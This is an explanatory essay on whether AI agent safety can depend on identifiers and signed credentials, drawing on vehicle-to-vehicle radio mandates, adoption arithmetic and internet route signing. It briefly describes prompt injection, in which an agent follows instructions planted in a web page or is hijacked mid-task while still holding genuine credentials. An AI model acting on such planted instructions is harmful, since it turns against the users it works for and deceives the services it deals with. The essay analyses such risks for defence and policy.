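# Whether AI agent safety can rely on every party carrying identification and signals

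## What identification and signals are supposed to guarantee

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as browsing, buying or sending messages. To do this, it has to deal with people and programs that have no record of it, so many proposals for making agents safe assume that each agent will carry some means of recognition. This might be a beacon, which is a signal that a party broadcasts about itself so that others can notice, avoid or identify it, or a credential, which is a digitally signed statement about the party that others can check. Aircraft and ships have carried beacons for decades, and a website presents a credential whenever a browser opens a secure page.

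An online camera shop receives an order for a €900 camera from an AI agent it has never dealt with, for delivery to an address it has never used. The card may be stolen. The agent may have misunderstood its user, or followed an instruction planted in a malicious web page, an attack known as prompt injection. But the order may also be genuine, in which case refusing it loses the shop a sale. Earlier login systems also had trouble with parties that had no prior relationship. *How we got here*, a history from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, recalls that the SAML standard of the early 2000s worked well between institutions that already trusted each other but was "useless for strangers".

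### Four kinds of statement

At minimum, an identifier would show the shop that the caller is an AI. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes identifiers that show only that some agent took part, as well as richer ones that point to a particular agent. With only the first kind, the shop can route the request to an interface built for machines or slow it down, but it can't tell whether the order is a good one.

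Knowing who operates the agent helps the shop more, because it then has a company to complain to and a track record to look up. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its web requests so that a site can verify where they came from, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more specific identifier, one for each instance, which is roughly one user's session with the system. Two sessions of the same product can behave quite differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

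Identification and signals are also supposed to establish what the user permitted, such as spending up to €900 at a particular shop before Friday. Security engineers separate authentication (establishing who is calling) from authorization (establishing what the caller may do). Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A service can also check that an agent has authority for an action without learning the name of the person who granted that authority.

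The agent's intent is the hardest of the four to guarantee. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still lists as an open question how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A signature can show that an agent made a declaration, but not that the agent will keep to it. An agent that is hijacked by prompt injection halfway through a task still holds all its genuine credentials. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity layer now being built on the web will let a site know who is visiting but won't settle whether to let them in.

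People often assume a scheme establishes all four statements when it establishes only one. CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to try to detect non-humans, provide evidence only about whether the caller is a machine. An API token, the string a program presents to use an online service, usually identifies a user or device to that one service, and as Chan and colleagues note in their ID proposal, it does not carry over when the agent uses other services. From a well-known operator's signed request, the camera shop learns who runs the agent but not whether anybody asked for a camera.

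*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, lists what a service needs to know about a calling agent: who runs it, which agent it is, who sent it, what that person allowed, whether this request stays within those limits, and how to stop it and put things right. The list uses the check on limits in place of intent, which seems sensible because a shop can compare an order with a permission but cannot inspect a purpose.

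### Signatures, certificates and issuers

Anyone can type a respectable operator's name into a request. Digital signatures are meant to let the recipient check whether the request came from that operator.

Suppose a company called Fernhill runs the agent. Fernhill creates a pair of keys: a public key, here the numbers 3 and 33, which it publishes, and a private key, here 7, which it keeps secret. Its software uses a publicly known recipe to turn the text of the order into a short number, say 5. To sign, the software raises 5 to the seventh power (78,125), divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. It sends the order with the 14 attached. The shop's software applies the same recipe to the order and also gets 5. It then raises 14 to the third power (2,744), divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, so the two numbers match. If somebody had changed one camera to two in transit, the recipe would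 have produced another number, perhaps 6, and the check would have failed.

So anyone who has 3 and 33 can check a signature, and only the holder of the 7 can make one. (With numbers this small a schoolchild could find the 7. Real keys of this type run to six hundred digits or more.)

The shop now has a matching signature but doesn't know whose it is. A certificate identifies the key's owner. It contains the statement "this public key belongs to Fernhill Ltd" and is signed by an issuer, an organisation whose public key the shop's software already holds. The shop checks the certificate with the issuer's key and the order with Fernhill's. If a thief copies Fernhill's private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires, but this helps only if the shop checks whether it has been revoked.

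All this improves on the tokens that many agents carry today. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, explains that static API keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity, because anyone who gets hold of one can use it. By contrast, the signer of an order never sends the private key anywhere.

Still, the cryptography covers only part of what the shop needs. In their ID proposal, Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: altering an ID on its way, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections address the first and signatures the second, while the third requires some way of tying the ID to the agent's actual output. Even if all three attacks are stopped, the shop must still trust whoever wrote the ID, and the contents must be accurate. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024,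 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the public document describing the system, so an ID linking to that document would have been authentic but out of date. People have long been tempted to overlook this limit. In *Ten Risks of PKI*, Ellison and Schneier (2000) complained that sellers of certificates and issuing systems had oversold them as the answer to many network security problems.

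### The five links of a safety guarantee

For a signal to keep anyone safe, five things have to hold in the same encounter:

1. The party carries the signal.
2. The signal is working at that moment.
3. Its content is true.
4. The other side receives it and can read it.
5. The receiver then does the right thing.

Each of the five links can fail while the other four hold. A user who runs an agent on a home computer, without a company in between, may attach no identifier at all. A certificate may have expired. A certified claim may be false. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. They cite Edelman's 2009 evidence that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. They also note that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them,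 which is the fourth link.

The fifth gets the least attention and may be the weakest. People ignore warnings. Software can be stricter, as browsers are when they reject a website's invalid certificate, but Chan and colleagues concede in *IDs for AI Systems* that it remains unclear what information about an AI system would justify turning it away. A shop can therefore receive a valid credential from an agent and still have no rule for deciding whether to serve it.

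Coverage is the share of relevant encounters in which all five links hold. It is the product of the five links' success rates, so it can never exceed the lowest of them. In an invented example, 98% of the agents that call on the shop carry a credential, 99% of those credentials work, and 97% of the working ones are true. The shop receives 95% of the true ones and acts correctly on 60% of those it receives. Coverage is then 54%. Getting every agent to carry a credential would raise it only to 55%, while getting the shop to act correctly on 80% of the credentials it receives would raise it to 72%. If compliance with a mandate is measured only by how many parties carry the equipment, it can therefore appear near-perfect when barely half of encounters are protected.

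Multiplying the reliability of each link overstates the safety of the whole chain, because it assumes that failures are random. A thief with a stolen card deliberately looks for the link that will fail. If 1% of agents present false credentials, a disproportionate share of dangerous orders will involve that 1%.

### Preventing harm and assigning responsibility

How much a gap in coverage matters depends on what the signal is for. Some signals must arrive in time to prevent harm. Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio, for example, lets vehicles exchange position, speed and warnings. If a car at a blind corner isn't transmitting, it triggers no alert, and identifying its owner later can't undo a collision. If the signal is missing in one encounter in ten, those encounters are unprotected.

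A licence plate lets somebody trace a car's owner later, even though it can't stop the car at the time, and knowing this changes how people drive. Chan and colleagues make the same comparison in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* to explain what they call identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that can be held legally responsible. An intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when there is cause.

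This kind of accountability can work despite gaps. *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2016) argues that everyday security rests on value, locks and punishment, and that police and courts need to catch and punish offenders only "often enough". It adds that a forged credit card is quite safe to use at least a few times, and that people put up with this. If a fraudulent order gains the offender €900 and getting caught costs €10,000, a calculating offender gives up once the chance of getting caught passes 9%. Identifiers could therefore deter fraud even if most of the shop's traffic lacked them.

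The 9% has to be the individual offender's chance of getting caught. If dishonest operators can choose to send agents without identifiers, their chance may be close to zero, whatever the average is. So accountability works much better when the gaps in identification are random than when operators can choose to exploit them. It also requires a harm that money or punishment can address, and someone a court can reach.

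Besides checking a counterparty beforehand and attributing actions afterwards, Casper and colleagues list a third use, which is supporting intervention while an agent is misbehaving. If an agent malfunctions and floods discussion forums with spam, but shows each forum the same ID, several forums can report it to the company running it, and the company can shut it down. A few missed reports would do little harm, but a week's delay would let the spam continue.

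*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes the best case for using identifiers in an investigation, in which every action carries a signature and investigators follow the authorisations back, step by step, to a responsible human. *IDs for AI Systems* makes more modest claims. In its example of an agent that spawns helpers to make scam calls, Chan and colleagues admit that the police could trace internet addresses instead, and that IDs might only save time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests assigning responsibility in advance to fixed roles, such as the owner of a system, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive culprit afterwards. Identifying someone is also only the first step in a legal claim, and according to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

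### Two answers

One view is that the safety of AI agents must rest on every party carrying identification, because permissions, logs, cancellations and blame all have to attach to somebody. Casper and colleagues find that governance frameworks in several jurisdictions are converging on agent identity as a "foundational requirement", and China's 2026 guide on agents calls for a central registration platform. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that US intelligence official Doug Cossa has called for digital IDs for agents, while conceding that the government has no unified system for them across its agencies.

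The other answer is that safety has to hold without identification, and identification can only add to it. Loosemore would check any evidence an agent brings and separately limit the action itself: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt, a way to undo. Those limits protect the shop even when the software presents no evidence. Chan and colleagues make the related point in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that IDs need wide adoption before they are much use, whereas tools for reviewing or reversing an agent's actions are useful immediately, even if few others have them.

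The first answer works best inside a single organisation, which can issue the credentials, configure the agents and control the systems that read them. Official work has also started there. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of their initial effort, and NIST acknowledges that consumer-facing businesses may struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially when the customer has handed over a password. The camera shop is one of the cases left for later. Most of its customers are still people, who carry no agent credential, and an agent working through a customer's browser may look exactly like a person. If the shop treated every untagged party (anyone or anything that presents no identification, for whatever reason) as a suspect, it would turn away the public.

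## Vehicle-to-everything radio and why its mandates stalled

Most cars carry no beacon. For more than twenty years, governments and carmakers have tried to change this with vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio, especially vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication, which links cars to each other. In January 2017 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring a V2V radio in every new car, but it dropped the proposal in November 2023.

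### One avoided crash

Suppose two cars approach a crossroads at right angles, each at 50 km/h. A wall on the corner hides them from each other until both are 20 metres from the crossing. If each driver takes a second and a half to react, both cars travel 21 metres before braking, so they reach the crossing at full speed.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017) describes a vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio in each car that broadcasts a "basic safety message" containing the car's position, speed, heading and brake status, along with its recent and predicted path. The message leaves out the owner's name, the licence plate and the vehicle identification number. The technical requirements, printed in the same issue of the Federal Register (2017), call for ten messages a second, with a random shift of up to five milliseconds so that nearby radios don't all transmit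 at once. The signal has to carry at least 300 metres in every direction, with fewer than one message in ten lost. The 300-metre figure comes partly from a calculation for a driver who pulls out to overtake while another car is coming the other way.

When the cars are 60 metres from the crossing, they are 85 metres apart through the wall. Radio waves reflect off buildings and bend a little around their edges, so the messages still arrive. The receiving car first checks the digital signature on each message, much as the shop checked Fernhill's order. V2V radios change certificates often to make a car harder to track. The car's software then calculates that both cars will reach the crossing in 4.3 seconds. The other car isn't braking, so an application called Intersection Movement Assist sounds an alarm. The car travels 21 metres while the driver reacts and another 14 while braking, and stops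 25 metres before the crossing.

That margin also covers radio failures. Each lost message adds a delay of a tenth of a second, or 1.4 metres of travel, so eighteen in a row could go missing before the alarm came too late. The software could sound the alarm much earlier, but most cars approaching a junction are about to slow down anyway, so most early alarms would be false and drivers would soon learn to ignore them. Knowing whether the other driver's foot is on the brake helps the software avoid these false alarms.

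Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) can't give this warning because they need a line of sight. NHTSA estimated that sensors of the time had a range of 10 to 200 metres, and noted that snow, fog, dirt and shadows can all degrade them. A message can also report that a driver has just pressed the brake or turned the wheel before the car's movement shows it. But sensors can detect a pedestrian, a fallen tree or a thirty-year-old van without needing a signal from any of them. They also keep working between tall buildings, where the satellite positioning that V2V relies on may fail. V2V also can't help a driver who runs off an empty road.

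### How many crashes it would prevent

NHTSA estimated that V2V could prevent between 424,901 and 594,569 crashes and save between 955 and 1,321 lives a year. The agency started with all the crashes reported to US police in an average year between 2010 and 2013, then removed those that the proposed radios could not affect.

| Group of crashes | Crashes a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reported crashes | 5.5 million | 33,020 |
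| More than one vehicle involved | 3.8 million | 13,329 |
| Only cars, vans and other light vehicles | 3.4 million | 7,325 |
| Crossing or left-turn collisions among these | 1.07 million | 2,484 |
| Prevented once all light vehicles have V2V | 0.42 to 0.59 million | 955 to 1,321 |

The agency counted only two applications, Intersection Movement Assist and Left Turn Assist, which warns a driver who is about to turn across oncoming traffic. It left out rear-end and lane-change warnings, which on-board sensors could already provide. The estimate therefore covers only what radio would add to sensors, and it may be too low if radio turned out to have other uses. NHTSA expected the two applications to prevent roughly 40% to 56% of the crashes they were aimed at (the last row divided by the one above it).

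The figures depend on some generous assumptions. They are for 2051, thirty years after the rule was to take effect, when the applications were expected to be working throughout the fleet of light vehicles. The proposal would have required the radios but not the warnings. NHTSA assumed that carmakers would add the warnings voluntarily, about as fast as they had adopted other safety technology, because the extra cost would be very low once the radio was in place.

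Even with full coverage, the proposal would not have addressed the crashes that caused more than three quarters of road deaths, such as those involving pedestrians, motorcycles, heavy lorries or a single car. Saving a thousand lives a year is still a large benefit for a device that NHTSA expected to cost $135 to $301 per vehicle. NHTSA estimated benefits of $53 billion to $71 billion in 2051, against annual costs of $2.2 billion to $5 billion. Those costs excluded the radio spectrum's potential value to other users, which NHTSA planned to add in the final rule.

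Larger numbers have circulated since. When it announced the proposal, the U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, said that car-to-car and roadside radio together could prevent or soften up to 80% of crashes in which no driver was impaired. But a technology may prevent only some of the crashes it could address. In NHTSA's analysis, four applications could address 89% of collisions between light vehicles, while the two it counted would prevent 12% to 17% of them. *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), the department's national deployment plan, attributes to NHTSA a slightly higher estimate of 439,000 to 615,000 crashes prevented and calls this 13% to 18% of all reported crashes. It is 8% to 11% of the 5.5 million crashes in the table. The higher percentages fit only if the total is collisions between light vehicles.

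### The American attempt, 1999 to 2026

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages most US radio spectrum, set aside 75 megahertz (MHz) near 5.9 gigahertz for intelligent transport, including V2V. Licensing rules followed in 2003. Engineers took longer to agree on how the radios would work. The main standards for transmitting and signing messages came out between 2011 and 2013, and the standard for the safety message's minimum performance was not due until late 2015.

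These standards described Dedicated Short Range Communications (DSRC), a radio system in the same family as Wi-Fi. NHTSA based its proposal of 12 January 2017 on DSRC. The agency hoped to issue a final rule in 2019, start phasing in the radios in 2021 and have them in all new light vehicles by 2023.

A rival technology, cellular V2X (C-V2X), appeared the same year. It grew out of the standards for mobile phone networks, but two cars can use it to exchange messages directly, without a phone mast. A DSRC radio listens for a gap and then transmits, whereas C-V2X radios follow a common clock and reserve recurring time slots. Both can carry the same safety message, but a car with one kind of radio can't receive messages from a car with the other. NHTSA's proposal allowed other technologies only if they could communicate with DSRC, which C-V2X could not.

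Carmakers now had to guess which radio would become the standard. Toyota had planned to fit DSRC in its American cars from 2021, but shelved the plan in 2019. On 18 November 2020 the FCC gave the lower 45 MHz of the band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices, and required transport users to move from DSRC to C-V2X in the remaining 30 MHz. GAO's *Connected Vehicles* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, records that transport groups challenged the decision in court and lost in August 2022. By then the Department of Transportation had provided more than $800 million in related research grants, and transport agencies in 38 states held licences to use the technology, but few carmakers had produced cars that could exchange the messages.

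NHTSA withdrew its proposal on 20 November 2023. In its Federal Register notice (2023), the agency cited a new radio protocol and changed spectrum rules, and said it would need significant analysis before deciding whether a V2V standard was appropriate.

The 2024 plan relies on persuasion, with no mandate or dedicated funding. Its vehicle targets are modest, with two carmakers committed by 2028 and six carmakers with twenty capable models by 2036. Its road targets are much more ambitious, with V2X at 75% of the nation's intersections by 2036. Before the FCC adopted permanent rules for C-V2X in November 2024, states and others needed individual waivers to use it. The FCC had granted fifty by that April.

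The federal government has since put money into a $60 million programme with sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Each site must demonstrate a working system to receive funding for the next phase. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*, Texas held its demonstration on 14 July 2026 and Utah on 11 and 12 August, with Arizona's planned for later in the year. Both demonstrations included warnings for drivers about to run a red light, protection for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and traffic signals that give priority to emergency vehicles. In Texas, the system kept reporting the status of the traffic lights to drivers when a storm made the lights barely visible from the road. Cars with factory-installed equipment took part in both demonstrations, so the roadside units evidently work with more than add-on kits. The demonstrations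 can't show how many crashes the system would prevent in ordinary traffic.

The emphasis on roadside equipment makes sense. As soon as a transport agency equips a junction, the driver of the only V2X car in town can get red-light warnings from it, whereas car-to-car radio would give that driver no warnings until other cars had it too.

### Why it stalled

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes and has long pressed for V2V, blames regulatory uncertainty. A carmaker chooses a car's hardware years before the car goes on sale and has little reason to include a radio if the government may reassign the frequencies. The timing after 2017 fits this explanation well. Automotive organisations broadly agreed in their comments on the proposal that NHTSA would have to revisit the mandate if the rules for the band changed, which is what happened. Regulatory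 uncertainty is a weaker explanation for the earlier years, when the band was safe for a long time and carmakers still didn't use it.

The FCC argued that the transport sector had done little with the spectrum in two decades, while demand for Wi-Fi kept growing. This was true but a bit unfair, since the standards that would let different makes of car communicate were barely finished when NHTSA made its proposal. By 2020 the argument was also partly circular. The FCC took most of the band because carmakers were holding back, but they were doing so because it looked as though they might lose the band.

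NHTSA's proposal had given a more basic reason. Someone who buys a V2V car mostly improves the safety of other people who have V2V cars, and at the start there are hardly any. The agency conceded that benefits in the first several years would be "quite low", and estimated that total benefits would overtake total costs between 2029 and 2032. It rejected a softer rule that would only set standards for carmakers who chose to install V2V, because too few would.

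Privacy and security worried the public more than the industry. Of the 492 comments on the proposal, more than 350 came from individuals, and most of these raised concerns about hacking, privacy or sensitivity to electromagnetic fields. Most organisations supported a mandate. The privacy worry had some basis, since NHTSA admitted in a draft statement for owner's manuals that businesses and others could collect the broadcasts with special equipment, and that it did not regulate how they used them. The agency also discussed malicious software that might spread from car to car over the radio. But neither concern is among the official reasons for the withdrawal, and it's hard to find evidence that either was decisive.

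Better sensors probably hurt the V2V mandate more, even though they don't do the same job as the radios. Automatic emergency braking protects its first buyer immediately, whatever anyone else drives, and in March 2016 carmakers agreed to make it standard without a mandate. Some argued that sensors would match V2V's range by the time enough cars had radios. NHTSA replied that the two would remain complementary. That is true at blind corners, but a carmaker deciding where to spend $200 a car could agree and still choose sensors.

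The lack of benefit to early buyers explains more than the other factors because it applied in every year. It is why the technology needed a mandate, which then failed because of the fight over spectrum and standards.

### Europe, India and China

Europe's attempt to set common rules for V2X equipment also failed over the choice of radio, even though the rules would have left installation optional for carmakers. In March 2019 the European Commission adopted them as a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The act was based on a Wi-Fi-type system closely related to DSRC, and supporters of C-V2X complained that it favoured the rival technology. Parliament let it pass, but the member states blocked it in July.

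Volkswagen went ahead anyway and fitted its new Golf with the Wi-Fi-type radio as standard. European policy has since become neutral between the technologies, and Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Mercedes have chosen C-V2X for the next stage, according to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily on whether C-V2X will become compulsory. New cars that carry only C-V2X won't be able to exchange warnings with those Golfs.

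India now has the most ambitious plan. Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028* (2026) describes a draft rule, which the road transport ministry opened for a 30-day consultation. From 1 October 2027, any manufacturer that chose to install V2V would have to follow a new national standard, AIS-230, and from 1 October 2028 every newly made car, commercial vehicle and two-wheeler would need V2V. The draft avoids some of the problems the American proposal faced by choosing C-V2X from the start, and in June 2026 the telecoms department exempted the frequencies from licensing. The draft also covers motorcycles and scooters, which NHTSA's proposal left out. Earlier estimates put the cost at 5,000 to 7,000 rupees a vehicle, well below NHTSA's lowest figure.

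The date may slip. 5GAA (2026), an industry association that promotes C-V2X and has good reason to want the mandate, pointed out in its response that AIS-230 was still unfinished. It asked the ministry to consider separate dates for different kinds of vehicle, and for new models versus all new vehicles. Once the standard is final, manufacturers will need time to design, test and certify equipment. India will also need a working system for issuing the radios' security credentials. Two years is a short time for this work, since the American standards took more than a decade.

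China settled on a radio technology early, reserving spectrum for C-V2X in 2018, but left installation to carmakers. By early 2026 it had more than 11,000 roadside units, yet in the first half of that year only 4.03% of new passenger cars, about 344,000, had C-V2X as standard. The share of all cars must be lower still, since most cars on the road are older. 范 explains that the national standards were only recommendations, so carmakers would not pay for a safety feature that buyers don't notice. An executive at a company that sells the equipment complained that some manufacturers think a big screen sells more cars. China had no dispute like the American one over spectrum, so its low figure is good evidence that the early-buyer problem alone can hold V2V back.

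The Chinese government appears to have drawn the same conclusion. A draft national standard published for comment in July 2026 would require factory-fitted C-V2X in all new commercial coaches, lorries and tractor units from 25 months after it takes effect. The evidence of a planned mandate for other vehicles is weaker. An unnamed person in the industry told the paper that work on a compulsory standard had begun, with dozens of organisations in the working group. China's new-car safety ratings will also put more weight on C-V2X from 2027, with three new tests and stricter versions of three existing ones. Ratings could get around the early-buyer problem, because a good score can help sell the car even if the buyer never meets another equipped one.

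### Whether self-driving cars need it

In 2017 NHTSA expected V2V to help bring about "truly self-driving vehicles". Brad Templeton, a consultant who worked on Google's self-driving car project in its early years, has long argued that such cars can't depend on it. They will share the road with old cars that have no radio for decades, and with children, cyclists, deer and fallen cargo always. A self-driving car therefore has to be safe using its own sensors. Once it is, Templeton argues, messages from other cars add little, and the radio gives attackers another way in. Experience so far supports his view, since driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities without relying on broadcasts from the cars around them.

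No sensor can detect a car behind a wall, however good the software is, but a self-driving car can slow down at a blind corner. In the crossroads example, a computer that reacts in half a second needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, where the human driver needed 35. With 20 metres of visibility, it would only have to slow to about 48 km/h, though it would have to slow more on a wet road or at a tighter corner. Since slowing down already provides the safety, a good part of radio's benefit to a self-driving car is the time it saves.

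Radio still offers self-driving cars some safety benefit. Slowing down does not help much if a speeding driver runs a red light from behind a parked lorry and hits the self-driving car in the side. If the speeding car had a radio, a message could give two or three seconds' notice. The US government evidently still thinks combining automation with connectivity is worth exploring. In 2026 the Department of Transportation invited bids for up to $5 million to build and test prototypes that do this.

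The two positions are closer than they look, and differ on how much a car may do based on a message. Carmakers told NHTSA that they tend not to let any single sensor control a car's brakes or steering, and that they would treat V2V the same way. A warning that a car is coming is a good reason to slow down, even if the warning is occasionally wrong. But if a self-driving car took a blind corner faster because its radio had picked up nothing, it would be safe only on roads where every other vehicle was transmitting, and it would be most dangerous to cyclists without radios.

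## How protection changes when only some parties take part

If one car in ten has a V2X radio and cars meet at random, both cars have a radio in only 1% of encounters. In general, if a share p of parties has the equipment, both sides have it in p² of encounters, which is 25% when half the cars have radios and 81% when nine in ten do. If cars on the road had C-V2X at the 4% rate at which China's carmakers were fitting it in early 2026, two cars could exchange warnings in one encounter out of 625.

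A fault in either car's radio also removes the protection. If 90% of cars have radios and 95% of those radios work, 85.5% of cars have a working radio, and both cars have one in 73% of encounters. The chance that every member is equipped falls further in larger groups. Suppose ten agents each handle part of a task, and an investigator needs an identifier from every one of them to trace what happened. If each agent has a 95% chance of carrying an identifier, all ten carry one only 60% of the time. Each agent would need a 99.5% chance for the whole group to reach 95%.

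Automatic emergency braking works whether or not the other car has it, so the share of drivers it protects is p, the share of cars equipped with it. The table compares this with schemes that work only when both parties take part.

| Share with the equipment | Both sides need it | Both need it, 95% of units work | One side is enough | Both need it, adopters cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.9% | 10% | 5.5% |
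| 50% | 25% | 23% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 90% | 85.5% |

A two-sided scheme, which works only when both parties take part, provides most of its benefit at high participation. Raising participation from 10% to 20% adds three percentage points of coverage, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds seventeen. One-sided equipment adds ten points in each case.

In the last column, half of everyone's encounters are with their own kind (adopters with adopters, non-adopters with non-adopters), and the other half are random. Coverage at 10% adoption is then more than five times as high as with fully random encounters. In the extreme case, a region with a tenth of the country's cars fits radios to all of them, and those cars rarely leave. Nearly 10% of the country's encounters then have a radio on both sides, about the same share as one-sided equipment would protect. So a national adoption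 figure is of little use for judging a two-sided scheme without some idea of who meets whom.

When the two sides play different roles, p² becomes the product of each side's share. If 80% of agents carry credentials and 30% of websites check them, websites check credentials in 24% of visits.

### When the dangerous parties stay out

The analysis above gives every encounter equal weight, but most encounters would have gone fine without any signal. Protection depends on how many of the encounters that would otherwise have caused harm are covered.

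Suppose 90% of cars have working radios, but the other 10%, which tend to be old and badly maintained, cause 40% of the crashes. Both cars have working radios in 81% of all encounters between two cars. In a crash, the chance of a working radio is 60% for the car that causes it and 90% for the car it hits, so both cars have one in only 54% of crashes.

The gap gets much wider when people stay out on purpose. Suppose 2% of a website's callers are malicious and none of them carries a tag (any credential or other identifying signal), while 99% of honest callers do. The operator could truthfully report that 97% of its callers identify themselves, but tags meant to identify attackers would cover none of them.

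A regulator can sometimes get more protection from partial participation by starting with the parties that do the most damage. For crash-warning radios, it would be sensible to start with heavy lorries, because average coverage would stay low but the crashes covered would be among the worst. This approach works much better for accidents than for crime, because the parties that cause accidents don't intend the harm.

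### What a missing tag implies

The lack of a tag may still give the website some evidence that a caller is malicious, but only a little if most honest callers are untagged too. Suppose 200 of 10,000 callers are malicious and untagged, and 30% of the 9,800 honest callers carry tags. The other 6,860 honest callers are untagged, so an untagged caller has a 2.8% chance of being malicious, compared with 2% for a caller picked at random.

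If 90% of honest callers carry tags, only 980 of them remain untagged, and the chance that an untagged caller is an attacker rises to 17%. At 99%, 98 remain untagged and the chance is 67%. A missing tag becomes stronger evidence of an attacker because fewer honest callers lack one, even though the attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

If m is the malicious share of all callers, none of them tagged, and h is the share of honest callers with tags, the calculation is:

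P(malicious, given no tag) = m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − h))

The result depends heavily on m, the share of callers that are malicious, which websites often don't know. If only 0.1% of callers are malicious and 99% of honest callers carry tags, an untagged caller has a 9% chance of being malicious, compared with 67% for the first website. A rule that suits a ticket seller under constant attack could therefore be badly wrong for a public library.

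Attackers can also get tags, by stealing them or by registering. Suppose half of the 200 attackers do so while 90% of honest callers carry tags. The untagged group then contains 100 attackers and 980 honest callers, so the chance that an untagged caller is an attacker falls from 17% to 9%. The tagged group contains the other 100 attackers among 8,920 callers, so the chance for a tagged caller is 1.1%, compared with 2% for a caller picked at random.

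As more honest callers carry tags, websites have more reason to be wary of callers without them, which pushes the remaining honest callers to get tags. Attackers also have more reason to get them, so the 67% probably won't last if tags are easy to obtain.

### Why nobody wants to go first

Suppose a vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio costs €150, and its value to its owner rises in proportion to the share of other cars that have one, reaching €300 when they all do. When only 10% of cars have radios, a new one is worth €30, so a sensible buyer declines. If everyone reasons this way, the share never grows. Once half the cars have radios, a new one is worth its price, and beyond that point everyone else has a reason to buy. Economists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, one where nobody buys and one where everybody does, with the threshold between them at 50%. Every driver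 would be €150 better off if everybody bought than if nobody did, but no single driver's purchase can bring that about.

Buyers also ignore the benefit to others. With 30% of cars equipped, one more radio is worth €90 to its buyer and a combined €90 to the existing owners. The €180 total is more than the radio costs, but the buyer gets only half of that benefit.

Adoption could get past the threshold in several ways, which work better in combination. A subsidy of €105 would cut the buyer's cost to €45 and the threshold to 15%. If the radio also gave its owner €60 worth of benefits without any other cars, such as red-light warnings from roadside equipment, the threshold would fall from 50% to 30%. Benefits worth €150 would remove it. Clusters of owners also help, because the radio covers its cost from the first day when half of an owner's encounters are with other owners, as they might be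 for lorries at a port.

A mandate removes the choice of whether to install a radio, but if it covers only new cars, radios spread slowly. If a fifteenth of all cars are replaced each year, a third have radios after five years, and 11% of encounters are between two cars that have them. After ten years, that share is 44%. A government has to defend the cost for most of a decade before the benefit is easy to see, which helps explain why such mandates are politically fragile.

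### Signed routes on the internet

Internet routing has a longer record of partial adoption than V2V, and researchers have measured it in much more detail. The internet consists of about 77,600 networks, run by phone companies, universities, cloud providers and others. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass these announcements on. BGP has no built-in way to check them, so a network can announce somebody else's addresses and attract their traffic. Engineers call this hijacking, and thieves have used it to divert cryptocurrency.

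Origin checking is the simpler of two main defences. The owner of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks discard announcements that contradict the record. They normally still accept announcements for addresses that have no record. The more ambitious defence is path signing, standardised as BGPsec, in which every network along a route adds a signature so that the recipient can check the whole path.

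Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, asked how much security path signing would add if only some networks adopted it and every network already checked origins. They simulated attacks on a map of 39,056 networks. In each attack, one network falsely claimed a direct link to the target. Origin checking can't catch this lie, because the announcement still names the right owner. They measured how many networks would keep sending their traffic to the real target, averaged over the possible pairs of attacker and target.

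Without any path signing, at least 60% of networks sent traffic to the owner. The false claim puts the attacker one step further away than the owner, and networks generally prefer short routes.

The benefit of adding signatures depended on what a network did when the signed route was longer or more expensive than an unsigned one. The study used an earlier survey of 100 network operators, 71 of whom answered this question. The table's best case is the highest share of networks that could avoid the attack, no matter which networks adopted path signing. The last column gives the gain for attacks on 17 large content providers when roughly half of all networks had adopted path signing.

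| When an operator would choose the signed route | Operators | Best case | Gain with about half adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10% | about 100% | at least 26 points |
| Only if no cheaper route exists | 20% | 89% | at least 9.4 points |
| Only if no cheaper or shorter route exists | 41% | 75% | at least 4 points |

Across all targets, the gain with half adopting was about 24 points under the first rule and much smaller under the other two. Even with universal adoption, the most popular rule could add at most 15 points to the 60% that networks already had.

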